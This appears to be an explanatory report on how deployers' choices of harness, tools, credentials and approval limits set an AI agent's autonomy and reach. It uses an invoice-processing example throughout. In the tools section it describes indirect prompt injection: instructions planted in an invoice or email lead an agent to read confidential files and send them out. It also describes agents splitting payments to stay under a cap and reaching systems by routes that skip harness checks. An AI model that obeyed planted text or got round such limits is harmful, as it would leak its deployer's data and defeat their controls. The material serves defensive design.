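# How deployers' choices of tools, permissions, safeguards and compute shape an AI agent's autonomy

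## What a deployer decides, and how autonomy differs from capability

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a goal over several steps by calling tools, which are functions such as a web search, a file editor or a payment form. The same model may also answer questions in a chat window, but an agent has different software and settings around the model. These determine which tools the model can call, whose accounts it works through, which actions need a person's approval, which safeguards (measures that block, refuse or flag harmful behaviour) are running, and how much computing the agent may use before it stops. The deployer is whoever configures and runs the system for a purpose, and they can choose many of these settings.

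The word "agent" has no settled meaning. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares two companies' definitions. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", which emphasizes independence from the user. Anthropic's definition describes a language model that directs its own processes and tool use, so it emphasizes the model's control over the sequence of steps. A system can be highly independent of its user even if the model has little control over the steps, and the reverse is also possible.

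### How a model becomes an agent

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. To act, it needs a harness, the software around the model that passes it information, runs the tools it requests and controls when it stops. Liu (2026) describes the cycle in *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, a report from the United Nations University's institute in Macau. The harness assembles a prompt from its instructions and the history so far. The model returns text, which may include a tool call, a structured request to run a function. The harness checks the request against its permission rules, runs the function if the rules allow it, adds the result to the history and calls the model again. When the history grows too long, the harness removes stale results and replaces older material with a summary. A cap on the number of rounds keeps the cycle from running forever.

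*Trustworthy agents in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) illustrates the cycle with a user who asks Claude, Anthropic's model, to submit the receipts from a business trip. The agent transcribes each photo, extracts the amount and vendor, picks a category and submits the claim. One hotel charge fails because it exceeds a nightly cap. The agent may then pause to ask the user whether it should fetch the expense policy from their company's shared drive, and continue once the user agrees. Without a connection to the expense system, the same model could read the receipts but not submit the claim. With a different instruction in the harness, it might flag every expense over a hundred dollars, or wait for the user to confirm each claim before submitting it.

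Liu separates the harness from the environment (the files, browsers and databases in which the agent acts) and from the platform (the commercial channel that delivers the agent). Anthropic instead counts four components (model, harness, tools and environment) and puts the product in which the agent runs under "environment". A reader comparing two vendors' documents may therefore find the same permission under the harness in one and under the environment in the other.

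Most older systems were what Liu calls workflows, in which an engineer scripted the sequence of steps and the model filled in some of them. Under a harness, the model chooses the sequence and the engineer sets the conditions under which it may do so. Many production systems mix the two. Wherever the model chooses the steps, human control consists largely of limits. A harness without a permission check will execute a destructive tool call, and if it keeps no record of the run, nobody can later reconstruct what happened.

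### Who controls which setting

The roles in building and using an AI agent are usually divided among four parties. The developer trains the model. A product builder makes an agent product on top of someone else's model. The deployer configures that product, or its own harness, and runs it for a purpose. The user gives the agent requests. Contracts and the options a product offers can change this division.

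| Party | What it normally controls |
|---|---|
| Developer | The model's training, including what it tends to refuse; safeguards on the developer's own service |
| Product builder | The harness, the tools on offer, the default approval rules, and which defaults customers can change |
| Deployer | Which tools to connect and to which accounts; which actions need approval; what starts the agent; how much it may spend |
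| User | The request, the answers to approval prompts, and the stop button where there is one |

Most companies that build agent products do not control the underlying model. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 widely used agent products, drawing on public material and correspondence with the companies, and finds that almost all rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. In its case study of HubSpot's Breeze, OpenAI supplies the models, HubSpot runs the platform, and HubSpot's business customers create agents by filling in templates. New agents need approval for their actions by default, but agents that start automatically, for example when a database record changes, can work in the background without it. Staufer and colleagues call the result "a joint product of the platform and the business user". The platform cannot foresee everything customers will do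 with their agents, and customers have no way to inspect the model.

One organisation or person can also hold several of these roles. OpenAI trains the model behind ChatGPT Agent, builds the harness and hosts the virtual computer on which the agent works. A developer or test institute that runs a model in its own evaluation is a deployer during that evaluation. A programmer who connects an open-source harness to a commercial model and sets it to work on her own files is product builder, deployer and user at once. Governance documents divide these roles differently. Singapore's framework for agentic AI has organisations allocate responsibilities among developers, deployers, operators and end users, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026). Statutes define "provider" and "deployer" more narrowly.

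Deployers can let users choose some settings from a set of options the deployer defines. In Anthropic's own apps, the user can set each kind of action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block". For example, a user can let the agent read a calendar freely but require approval before it sends invitations.

In a hypothetical example, a company uses an agent to handle its suppliers' invoices. The agent reads each invoice, compares it with the matching purchase order and enters the payment in the company's accounting system. It handles 200 invoices a day, at 25 an hour, and the average invoice is for $2,000. A developer supplies the model, and an accounting-software firm supplies the agent product. The company is the deployer, and a clerk in its accounts department is the user. The company has yet to decide whether the clerk confirms payments, which accounts the agent can access and how long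 it may keep trying when an invoice does not match.

### Capability, autonomy and reach

An AI agent's capability, autonomy and reach are easy to confuse. Capability is what the agent can do when it has the means. Autonomy is how far it acts without human direction or approval in a given deployment. Reach is what it can read and change with its tools and permissions. Several papers call reach "agency".

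*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) distinguishes an agent's autonomy from its reach, or how much it can affect. An agent whose only tool is a calculator has very little reach, but it may run all day in the background of an application without supervision. It then has more autonomy than an agent that has many tools but stops to ask its user before acting.

Reach has its own gradations. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, give five:

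1. The model works only on the text that someone hands it.
2. It has safe local tools, such as a code checker sealed off from other systems.
3. It can read outside sources but change nothing in them.
4. It can make changes that are cheap to undo, such as a draft case note.
5. It can make changes that are costly to undo, such as a payment or a final filing.

They treat reversibility as a property of the action, regardless of who approves it. A payment is no easier to recover because a manager signed off on it. They also note that the same model may have read-only access to a database in one deployment and write access in another, where it could do more damage.

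### Five levels, defined by what the user does

Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which an agent's designer intends it to operate without the user's involvement, and they grade it by the role left to the user. To show that the level of autonomy can change while everything else stays the same, they use a single agent and a single request. The agent's model can operate a graphical interface. Its tools are interface navigation, web browsing, code execution and document writing, and it works on an ordinary computer that it shares with the user. The user asks for help understanding how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT's release in 2022.

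At level 1 the user is an operator. She plans the research and opens the browser herself. The agent suggests search queries, summarises a report when she clicks a button and completes lines of code as she types. It doesn't carry out anything until she invokes it or accepts a suggestion.

At level 2, she is a collaborator. The agent drafts a plan, and she edits it so that the agent reads the reports and she analyzes the data. They then work in parallel. If the agent hits a paywall, it notifies her, and if it starts citing papers that do not exist, she can take over its work immediately.

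At level 3 she is a consultant. The agent leads and consults her on which strands of literature to pursue. She can comment, pause the run and ask for changes, but she may be unable to take over or edit the output directly.

At level 4, she is an approver. The agent shows her its plan only to inform her. It comes back to her when it cannot proceed alone, for instance because it needs a password, or when it reaches an action that she said in advance would need her consent. Feng and colleagues mark the boundary between levels 3 and 4 by how the agent settles the format of the final report. A level 3 agent may ask what she wants from the report, whereas a level 4 agent has already picked a format and asks her to confirm it.

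At level 5 she is an observer, who can only read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch. The agent resolves obstacles on its own and delivers a finished report.

The same model, with the same tools on the same computer, can operate at any of the five levels. This is the essay's central argument, and it is hard to dispute as a point about design, because a highly capable agent that must consult its user before every action still has low autonomy. In the essay, the "agent developer" who builds the agent chooses the level, but the deployer is often someone else. For example, a developer may ship a product that asks for approval before each payment, and a customer may then turn off that approval step.

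Staufer and colleagues applied the five levels to the 30 products in their study. They rated chat assistants that take turns with the user at levels 1 to 3 and browser agents at levels 4 to 5. For platforms on which businesses build their own agents, they rated design and deployment separately. Designing an agent with help from the platform's AI is level 1 or 2. Once deployed, the agent often runs at levels 3 to 5, triggered by an incoming email or a changed record, with no person involved during the task. The researchers based these ratings on documents and demos, without running experiments on the agents' behavior, and Kevin Feng is an author of both works, so the study is more an application of the scale than an independent check on it.

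Feng and colleagues also propose a certificate that would state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. An outside body would issue it to the agent's builder for one set of technical specifications and one operating environment. Under the rules in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, a new tool or environment can invalidate the certificate, and the builder must then renew it. Deployers make such changes all the time, so they could invalidate a builder's certificate, and the essay does not explain how the builder would find out.

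### ExxonMobil's two scales

*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) is a framework written at ExxonMobil, a company that deploys agents. It rates what an agent can do on one scale (C1 to C5) and what the company lets it do on another (A1 to A5). The comparison is with ordinary employment, where a person may be able to do a job and still need a signature first. Each capability level limits how much autonomy the company may grant, so a C3 system may go no higher than A3 and a C4 system no higher than A4.

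| Level | Capability (C) | Allowed autonomy (A) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recognises patterns or does simple reasoning when called | "Hands on": a person starts every bounded task |
| 2 | Reasons well enough to advise | "Instructions on": the agent recommends and people carry out |
| 3 | Plans and calls tools for a task that a person has defined | "Eyes on": the agent acts under supervision, with approval, a way back or some other mitigation |
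| 4 | Plans and completes open-ended work from a goal | "Mind on": people set the goal and the limits but approve no single steps |
| 5 | Runs, monitors and adapts a whole operation | "Mind off": people set policy and the agent decides within it |

The A levels do not match Feng's levels of the same number. A level 2 collaborator on Feng's scale does its share of the work, while an A2 agent only gives advice. The A scale is also slightly inconsistent at its lower levels, because an A1 agent may execute a small task when a person calls it, but an A2 agent executes nothing. Zheng and colleagues expect most real applications to fall between A1 and A3.

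Reviewers first rate the system's capability from observable behaviour, such as planning and tool use, which sets the highest autonomy level available. They then decide whether the risk is acceptable at that level, considering the possible impact, whether people can reverse the agent's actions, who would answer for a failure and what mitigations exist. If the risk is too high, they consider lower levels, down to A1. If it is too high even at A1, the company does not deploy the system in that form and sends it back for redesign. ExxonMobil judges whether the risk is acceptable using its existing risk questionnaires, and the paper advises other organisations to use their own or create some, so most of the judgement happens outside the framework.

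The main worked case is an agent that finds and repairs data gaps in a platform that takes in live sensor readings from drilling. A supervising agent receives a request such as "find and fix data gaps" and routes it to specialised sub-agents. One detects the gap, another reads the job logs to work out the cause, and another triggers a repair job. Each sub-agent rates C3 on its own, but the reviewers rated the whole system C4 because it breaks a goal into parts and coordinates the work. This is a useful precaution, since rating the parts separately would have set the ceiling one level too low for what the system can do.

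ExxonMobil runs the agent at A3, one level below the ceiling. A person monitors the outcomes, approves consequential actions and can step in or reverse them. Zheng and colleagues worry that without oversight the backfill job, which re-creates missing data, could corrupt downstream systems, lower data quality without anyone noticing, or waste computing. They also justify A3 on the ground that repairs are reversible and staff can check outputs against the true data. These two arguments are somewhat in tension, because reversibility limits harm only if somebody spots the error in time, and the errors they fear most include ones that nobody notices. Zheng and colleagues add that A2, where the agent recommends repairs and people carry them out, would also suit the system, and that the company could move between A2 and A3 without rating the agent's capability again.

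In the second, stricter case, an agent helps engineers in ExxonMobil's unconventional oil fields, who review about 20,000 unstructured field reports a year, to search the reports, read drawings and size equipment. Its capability is rated C3, but it runs at autonomy level A2, as an adviser. Nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once it is down the well, and there is no outside record to check the agent's conclusions against. The deployer chose the autonomy level based on these facts about the oil field, which no model developer would have known.

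### How far the separation holds

Capability still limits how much autonomy is useful. A deployer can give the weakest model level 5 autonomy by removing every approval prompt, but the work will be poor. According to Safin and Balta, people have fewer chances to correct errors as autonomy rises, so the deployer must either narrow the agent's reach or use a model that makes fewer mistakes. Work that needs a person's approval under a weaker model may run unattended under a stronger one. In one of their public-sector examples, an agent sorts incoming documents and emails each to the responsible unit. The designers had the option of requiring an expert to confirm every dispatch, but as the classifier grew more accurate, they left that check out of the production system and sent a person only the items on which the classifier's confidence was low. Safin and Balta give no error rates for the system,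 so the example illustrates their reasoning without testing it.

The test that Feng and colleagues propose for assigning autonomy levels, which their essay sketches but does not run, also ties autonomy to capability, though less openly. An evaluator first runs the agent alone and rates it level 5 if it reaches a set success rate. Otherwise, the evaluator adds the kind of help a level 4 user would give, then level 3, and so on until the agent passes. This finds the least human involvement the agent needs to succeed, which is close to a measure of capability. An agent that could pass alone, but that its builder designed to ask permission, might well be rated level 5, so the test as sketched does not measure the design choice that the essay is about.

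ExxonMobil's ceiling has a different weakness. It depends on general abilities such as planning, but whether the system is good enough at the specific task seems to be what matters. A spam filter does little beyond recognising patterns, so it is rated C1 and limited to A1, where a person starts every task. Yet spam filters routinely run unattended. Zheng and colleagues could reply that a spam filter is not an agent, since they treat C1 systems mostly as models and tools. Feng and colleagues seem closer to right in allowing that a less capable agent can work autonomously on simple, well-defined tasks.

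An agent's capability also depends on its harness, so a rating set before deployment may not hold if the harness changes. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for one model on a benchmark of unfamiliar games. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness, which lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. It scored 99.9%, at lower cost, with a harness that preserves its reasoning between requests and compacts long histories. With reasoning effort set to none in the second harness, it still scored 96.7%, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. OpenAI had reported a similar effect for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). This is only one benchmark, and companies have an incentive to publicise the settings that make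 their models score well, but a 37-point gap is too large to ignore. Liu concludes that capability belongs to the model and harness together, and that institutions should evaluate the two together. On that view, a C3 agent may no longer be C3 after a deployer changes its harness, so its allowed level needs to be reviewed even though the model is the same.

Neither framework shows that its levels predict harm. Feng and colleagues note that if a level 4 agent needs only one easy approval to do what a level 5 agent does alone, the two carry similar risks. The calculator agent has high autonomy but could break almost nothing. An agent's reach, and the care with which people approve its actions, may matter more than its level. ExxonMobil's paper reports no count of errors at A3, no comparison with A4 or A2, and no test of whether two review teams would give one system the same rating. It leaves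 that evaluation to future work. Comparing the losses from the same agent on the same work at two different levels would settle the question. Until someone publishes that comparison, a company that moves an agent from A3 to A4 knows exactly which human checks it has removed, but has to estimate the effect on losses from its own records.

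## Tools: what an agent can read and change

An agent reads and changes things through its tools. Without them, a model cannot act, and it also has to guess at whatever it cannot see, such as whether the last step worked, as Granados (2026) points out in *MCP 2026 changes the rules*.

### One cycle of tool use

*Tools* (2026) describes how a model finds and calls tools under the Model Context Protocol, a widely used connection standard. In the standard, a server is a program that offers one or more tools, and a client is the part of the harness that connects to it. If the company in the invoice example connects its agent to a server for its accounting system, the client first requests a list of the server's tools. The server returns each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and the inputs it takes. A payment tool might need a supplier number, an amount and a date.

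The harness puts this list into the prompt along with the clerk's request and starts its usual cycle. If the model outputs a call to look up a purchase order, the client passes the call to the server, which runs the function. The result goes back to the model, which then selects its next action.

The server also returns errors to the model. If the model enters a date in the wrong format, the error message explains the problem, and the model can correct the date and try again. The standard treats broken business rules the same way. If the accounting system rejects a payment for exceeding a limit, the agent learns the reason. It might then ask the clerk what to do, or split the payment into two that each fall under the limit, so a cap on single payments is weak protection without a cap on the total.

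The list of tools can change after the deployer has approved it. A server's owner may add a tool, and the server can then notify the client, which fetches the new list. Unless the harness keeps the list fixed, the agent can gain tools without the deployer changing any setting. Servers can also attach notes about how a tool behaves, for instance that it only reads data. The standard requires clients to treat these notes as untrusted unless the server is trusted, because they may be inaccurate.

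The Model Context Protocol recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to deny a tool call. It leaves consent and security policy to the host application (the harness), so a product that never asks for approval can comply with the standard as fully as one that asks before every call.

### Why adding a tool is cheap

Without a shared standard, each AI product needs its own connector for each service, so connecting ten products to twenty services would take up to 200 connectors. A shared standard reduces this to thirty pieces of software, one for each product and one for each service. Anthropic's *What is Model Context Protocol?* compares the protocol to USB-C, the plug that fits most devices.

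Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol in November 2024. It had more than 10,000 active public servers by December 2025, according to Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* (2025). The project's blog, Model Context Protocol (2025), reported over 97 million monthly downloads of the protocol's development kits and support in ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot.

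A programmer can add a server to a coding agent with a single command. Writing new servers has also become easier. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, found traces of AI coding agents in 62% of the new servers published in February 2026, up from 6% in January 2025. It identified 177,436 tools on 19,388 public servers, or about nine per server, so a deployer who connects a server for one function will often get several others. Working out what all of these tools can do takes longer than installing them, and the installation doesn't require it.

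### Six kinds of tool

It helps to sort tools by their effects.

| Kind | What the invoice agent could do with it | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Open invoices and supplier files | Confidential data enters the prompt, as does any text an outsider has planted |
| Write | Update a supplier's bank details | Later payments rely on the changed record |
| Run code | Reconcile a month of invoices with a script | The code may do the work of every other kind of tool |
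| Communicate | Email a supplier about a mismatch | Information leaves the company |
| Spend | Enter a payment | The money may be hard to recover |
| Remember | Note that a supplier bills in euros | A mistake carries over into later runs |

Stein divides tools more coarsely. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the agent. Stein counts memory as reasoning, although a wrong note about a supplier's bank account could misdirect payments for months.

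Stein estimates that action tools rose from 27% of tool use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Most of them support medium-stakes work such as editing files, but tools for financial transactions are growing fast. The estimate is based on downloads, which count installations rather than calls. Download figures exist for only about a fifth of the servers and are heavily skewed towards software developers. Stein warns that they may mostly reflect what developers try out. The figures are decent evidence that agents are gaining more ways to act, but weak evidence of how often an agent in an accounts department, for example, uses these tools.

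### Terminals and browsers

A tool that looks up purchase orders does only that, whereas a terminal runs any command that the agent's account allows, and a browser can operate most websites. These general-purpose tools can therefore substitute for tools that the deployer never listed.

Stein gives the example of Google Drive, where ChatGPT can reach a user's files through a dedicated Drive tool, through a browser if it has the user's login, or through a code tool if it has an access token. Leaving out the Drive tool blocks only the first route. Likewise, the company might give its invoice agent a terminal to convert unusual file formats. Even without an email tool, the agent could then send a supplier's file to an outside address with one command if its credentials and network settings permit it, so the deployer can no longer tell from the tool list what the agent can do.

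Safin and Balta hold that a new tool increases an agent's reach only if it lets the agent do something it could not do before. Removing a tool therefore reduces reach only if no other tool can do the same job. Taking the file editor away from an agent that keeps its terminal may make the deployer feel safer but barely reduce the agent's reach, because the agent can still edit files through the terminal.

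OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, an entry in a security community's list of the ten main risks in applications built on language models, recommends avoiding open-ended tools where possible. Its example is an application that must write output to a file. If a developer lets the model run shell commands to do this, the model can also run any other command. A tool that only writes files leaves far less scope for damage.

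Narrow tools are also easier to restrict further. Safin and Balta call it tool fencing when the tool itself limits the targets or values it accepts. A payment tool could reject any payee not in the supplier register, whatever the model requested. Filtering a terminal's commands is harder, because many different commands have the same effect and the filter has to catch them all.

General-purpose tools are still popular, making up 14.3% of the tools in Stein's data but 45.4% of downloads. These figures are rough because an AI model sorted the tools, and human experts agreed with its general-or-narrow label only 72% of the time. The demand is understandable for programming, since nobody can list in advance every command a task will need. An invoice agent does much the same thing 200 times a day, so its deployer has less reason to give it general-purpose tools.

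### Harmless tools in combination

Suppose the invoice agent has one tool for reading supplier files, which contain negotiated prices and bank details, and another for sending email, so that it can query mismatches. Neither tool looks dangerous on its own, because leaking the confidential details would require both reading the files and sending their contents out of the company.

An agent that can both read files and send email can be tricked into leaking data. A dishonest supplier could add a line to an invoice telling the agent to collect all other suppliers' prices and email them to a given address. The model receives the invoice as text in its prompt, just as it receives the user's instructions, and it may obey. It would then read the files with one permitted tool and send the prices with another. This is an indirect prompt injection, an attack in which someone plants instructions in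 material that the agent will read. Android Developers' *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities*, Google's guidance for app makers, describes the same pattern on a phone, where a tricked model reads an app's private database and sends the contents out through an email function or a call to another service.

Reviewers who approve tools one at a time will miss this. The number of pairs grows much faster than the number of tools. Six tools form 15 pairs, and thirty form 435. Reviewers can avoid checking every pair by marking which tools bring in private data, which bring in text from outsiders and which can send information out, then looking for agents that have all three capabilities.

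Some tools belong in more groups than their names suggest. A tool that fetches web pages can also send data, because the agent can put confidential information into the web address it requests, and the site's owner will receive it. Removing the agent's email tool would not prevent this.

### OWASP's account of excessive agency

OWASP defines excessive agency as the vulnerability that lets an application take damaging actions when its model's output is unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated. The cause of the bad output does not matter. It may be an attack, a badly written prompt or simply a weak model. OWASP traces the vulnerability to one or more of three root causes:

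- **Excessive functionality:** the agent has functions it does not need. For example, a developer wants it to read documents, but the chosen extension can also modify and delete them. A plug-in may also remain available after a trial has ended.
- **Excessive permissions:** the tool has more rights in other systems than its task requires, such as a database login that can delete records when the agent only has to read them.
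- **Excessive autonomy:** the application carries out high-impact actions, such as deleting a user's documents, without confirmation.

The first two concern reach and the third concerns autonomy, so OWASP's "agency" is broader than the term in Safin and Balta.

OWASP's main example is a personal assistant that summarises incoming email. It needs to read messages, but the developer has picked a plug-in that can also send them. An attacker sends an email whose text tricks the model into searching the inbox for sensitive information and forwarding it to the attacker. OWASP suggests that the developer use a plug-in that only reads mail, connect to the mail service with read-only rights, make the user review every draft and press "send", or combine these remedies. Limiting how many messages the agent can send per hour would not prevent the leak but could reduce the damage.

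These remedies are not equally strong. If the assistant also has a terminal, a read-only extension may not stop it from sending mail, because it could contact the mail service through the terminal instead. Read-only rights would prevent that too, as long as the assistant has no other login. Manual review works only if the user reads the drafts. OWASP generally advises having the receiving system check whether an action is allowed, instead of relying on the model to decide.

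The invoice agent is a harder case because its job includes writing to suppliers, so the company cannot take away its ability to send email. The company could restrict the email tool to addresses in the supplier register. This would stop a leak to a stranger, but not to a registered supplier who planted the instruction. The company could remove most of the remaining risk by giving the agent only the file of the supplier whose invoice it is handling.

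Excessive agency rose from sixth place to third in the 2026 edition of OWASP's list, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP (2026) says that the new edition draws on thousands of real incidents as well as expert opinion. In the same announcement, Michael Bargury of Zenity, a security firm with a commercial interest in the subject, calls excessive agency the risk on which the experts and the incident record agree most clearly. Checking opinion against incidents is an improvement on a poll of practitioners, but the ranking does not measure how often such failures happen.

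### The same model with and without tools

In *OSWorld-MCP*, Jia, Liao and colleagues (2025) ran several models on the same 361 computer tasks under two conditions. In the first, the model could only operate the screen, using 11 basic actions such as clicking, typing and scrolling. In the second, it could also call tools from a set of 158 that covered seven common applications, including a spreadsheet and a code editor. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed, averaged over three runs.

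| Model | Screen only, 15 steps | With tools, 15 steps | Screen only, 50 steps | With tools, 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 8.3 | 20.4 | 12.8 | 25.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.4 | 20.5 | 13.3 | 27.2 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30.2 | 35.3 | 40.1 | 43.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 11.4 | 15.8 | 13.9 | 14.8 |

Both o3 and Gemini did better with tools and 15 steps than with the screen alone and 50 steps. At 15 steps, tools raised Gemini's score from 6.3% to 24.9% on the 250 tasks where reviewers had judged that a tool would help, and hardly changed it on the others.

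The tools probably suited the tasks better than a deployer's would, even though reviewers removed any that fitted only a single task. Jia and colleagues began with 264 candidates, and 72 of these came from code that o3 had written to solve tasks in the same benchmark.

Even in the screen-only condition, the agent could in principle do most of what the 158 tools do, because a mouse and keyboard are general-purpose tools. The added tools therefore mainly made the agent better at things it could already attempt. Similarly, a deployer who gives a narrow tool to an agent that already controls a computer may do little to expand what it can attempt, but may make it considerably more competent at both harmful and useful actions.

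More tools did not always help. By default, the harness showed the model only the tools for the application in use. When Jia and colleagues gave Gemini the full list of 158 instead, its score at 15 steps fell from 20.5% to 15.5%, and it used tools successfully less often. They attribute the drop to the length of the tool descriptions. Some of it may be noise, since shuffling the default list raised the score to 22.7%.

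Other tests also found that models do worse when given more tools. *HumanMCP* (2026) tested small, cheap models and measured only whether they picked the right tool. Accuracy fell by about ten percentage points as the list grew from 10 tools to 100. Gemini 2.0 Flash, for example, fell from 98.4% to 88.2%. *MCPAgentBench* (2025) tested the larger DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Qwen3-235B, and found that a score for efficient task completion declined only slightly as irrelevant tools were added.

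*Help or Hurdle?* (2025) tested six models, including GPT-4 and Claude 4, on knowledge questions, reasoning problems and coding tasks, with and without tools connected through the protocol. With the tools, performance fell by 9.5% on average and by 17.0% on coding. The models could already attempt these tasks from the prompt alone, so the material the tools returned may have distracted them more than it helped. The result is weak evidence about tools that take actions, because an agent cannot enter a payment without a payment tool, however good its model is.

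Together, the experiments suggest that a few relevant tools improve an agent's ability and that a long list can reduce it. Removing surplus tools should therefore make an agent safer and somewhat better at its work. The models tested all date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may handle long lists better.

The experiments are much less informative about how an agent behaves without supervision. Jia and colleagues recorded whether each task succeeded, how many steps it took and whether the agent used tools where they helped, but they did not count unwanted changes along the way. Claude 4 Sonnet failed more than half the tasks even with tools and 50 steps, and a failed run that changed nothing scored the same as one that ruined a spreadsheet. For the invoice agent, the first kind of failure would be an unpaid invoice that the clerk finds the next morning, and the second would be a payment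 to the wrong account.

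## Permissions: whose authority an agent acts with

A payment tool lets the invoice agent request a payment, but whether the accounting system carries it out depends on whose account the agent is using and what that account is allowed to do. Security engineers try to follow least privilege, the rule that a program gets only the access its task needs, and only for as long as the task needs it. An agent with more access than that has what OWASP calls excessive permissions.

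### How a tool call is authorised

Suppose the model asks to pay a supplier $1,900. Five things determine whether the payment goes through:

1. The identity is the account that makes the call. It could belong to the clerk, to the agent, or to several programs that share it.
2. The credential proves that the caller may use this identity. It may be a password, an API key (a long secret string that a program sends with each request) or a token (a digital pass from a login server).
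3. The scope is what the credential permits, for example entering payments but not editing supplier records.
4. The expiry is the time at which the credential stops working. A token may last for minutes, whereas many API keys work until somebody cancels them.
5. The receiving system makes the final check. Here the accounting system confirms that the credential is genuine, current and broad enough for this payment, then applies its own rules, such as a payment limit.

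A well-designed harness keeps the credential hidden from the model. The model writes the tool call, and the harness attaches the credential before sending the call. If someone has pasted a key into the prompt or saved it in a file the agent can open, the model can read the key and use it in ways nobody planned.

OAuth is a common standard for issuing tokens. It is the Model Context Protocol's main method of authorising agents, as Booth, Fisher and colleagues explain in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Under OAuth, the agent product sends the clerk to the accounting system's own login page. She signs in there, sees which rights the product is requesting and approves them. The login server then issues a token to the harness, which never receives her password.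 The company can later cancel the token without changing her password.

An ordinary OAuth token works for anyone who holds it. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a later post by two of the concept paper's authors, points to extensions that make tokens harder to misuse. Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession ties a token to a secret key. The harness proves with each request that it holds the key, so a thief who copies only the token cannot use it. Rich Authorization Requests replace a broad scope such as "payments" with a detailed one, such as a payment of up to $1,900 to one supplier against one purchase order. Transaction Tokens are meant to carry the original authorisation through a chain of agents and services, so that each passes on no more authority than it received.

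The Proof-of-Possession extension protects against token theft, but not against an agent that has the key and makes a bad payment. A detailed scope helps in both cases because it limits what anyone can do with the token.

### A borrowed login or an identity of its own

The quickest way to connect the invoice agent is to give it the clerk's password or run it on her computer under her account. The agent can then do everything she can, including tasks unrelated to invoices. Alternatively, the company can give the agent its own account and issue it short-lived tokens with narrow permissions.

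| | The clerk's login | The agent's own identity, with a narrow token |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent can do | Everything the clerk can do | Pay the supplier whose invoice is open, up to a limit |
| How long access lasts | Until the clerk changes her password | Until the token expires, perhaps 15 minutes later |
| What the log shows | The clerk made a payment | The agent made a payment on the clerk's behalf |
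| How to stop the agent | Change the password, which also locks out the clerk | Cancel the agent's credential |

If the log shows a wrong payment under the clerk's name, an auditor may be unable to tell whether she or the agent made it. NIST therefore wants each agent to have its own identifier, credentials and rights, and to be linked to the person or system that operates it. The US National Security Agency gives similar advice, according to *What the NSA Agentic AI Advisory Actually Requires*, a post from the authorisation company Permit.io. The agency also recommends replacing long-lived secrets with temporary credentials.

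An agent with its own identity can still have broad access. If the company registered the agent properly but made it an administrator of the accounting system, the logs would improve, but the agent could do more damage than with the clerk's login. NIST likewise notes that modern authorisation systems still allow broad roles.

If the clerk delegates work to an agent whose account can open salary records that hers cannot, she could ask it for her colleagues' salaries. To prevent this, the system should allow an action only if both the clerk and the agent have the right to it. A harder problem arises when the agent combines several sources and the result is more sensitive than any of them. Booth and colleagues ask how a system should decide whether the user may see such a result.

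Agents commonly work through borrowed or shared accounts. ITPro's *Over two-thirds of workers can’t identify actions taken by AI agents* reports a survey commissioned by Aembit, a company that sells access controls for software. It found that 52% of organisations used identities designed for software, 43% relied on shared service accounts and 31% let agents work under human identities. The figures overlap because an organisation may use several arrangements. Most respondents (68%) said they could not clearly tell agents' activity from people's.

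The problem is harder with consumers' agents, because a shop or bank has little control over the agent a customer brings and may not be able to tell it apart from the customer. The site's owner may also object to an agent that the customer has authorised, and this kind of dispute has already reached the courts.

NIST has not yet published a practical guide to any of this. Its concept paper was open for comment from February to April 2026 and drew over 600 formal responses (Galluzzo, 2026, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*). The project page from NIST's cybersecurity centre (NCCoE), *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, offers a summary of these comments and still invites more. The page uses "SI", for super intelligence, where the concept paper used "AI". The project's first phase covers agents inside organisations and leaves out external agents from untrusted sources.

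The concept paper asks how to establish least privilege when nobody can fully predict what an agent will need to do. *Back to the Future* recommends that organisations start with short-lived, tightly scoped tokens, which are already available. That seems right for the invoice agent, whose tasks are predictable, but it leaves the question largely unanswered for an agent with open-ended work.

### Where a limit can sit

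Suppose the company wants the clerk involved in every payment above $2,500. It can set that limit, or a related one, in five places.

| Place | Example | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | "Never pay more than $2,500" | The model overlooks the instruction or follows a conflicting one |
| Harness | Code rejects any payment call above $2,500 | The agent reaches the accounting system by a route that skips the code |
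| Credential | The token permits payments only up to $2,500 | The agent finds a second, broader credential |
| Network | The agent's computer can contact the accounting system and nothing else | A permitted system passes data on to a forbidden one |
| Isolated machine | The agent runs on a separate virtual computer that holds only today's invoices | The isolation has a flaw, or the deployer has left an opening for convenience |

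A model generates its output from all the text in its context, and an instruction in the prompt is only one part of that text. A good model will nearly always follow the instruction, but nothing forces it to. The harness check is ordinary code that runs after the model has written its tool call. If the amount is over the limit, as $2,600 is, the code rejects the call regardless of what reasoning or outside text led the model to make it. The check can still fail if it has bugs or covers too little.

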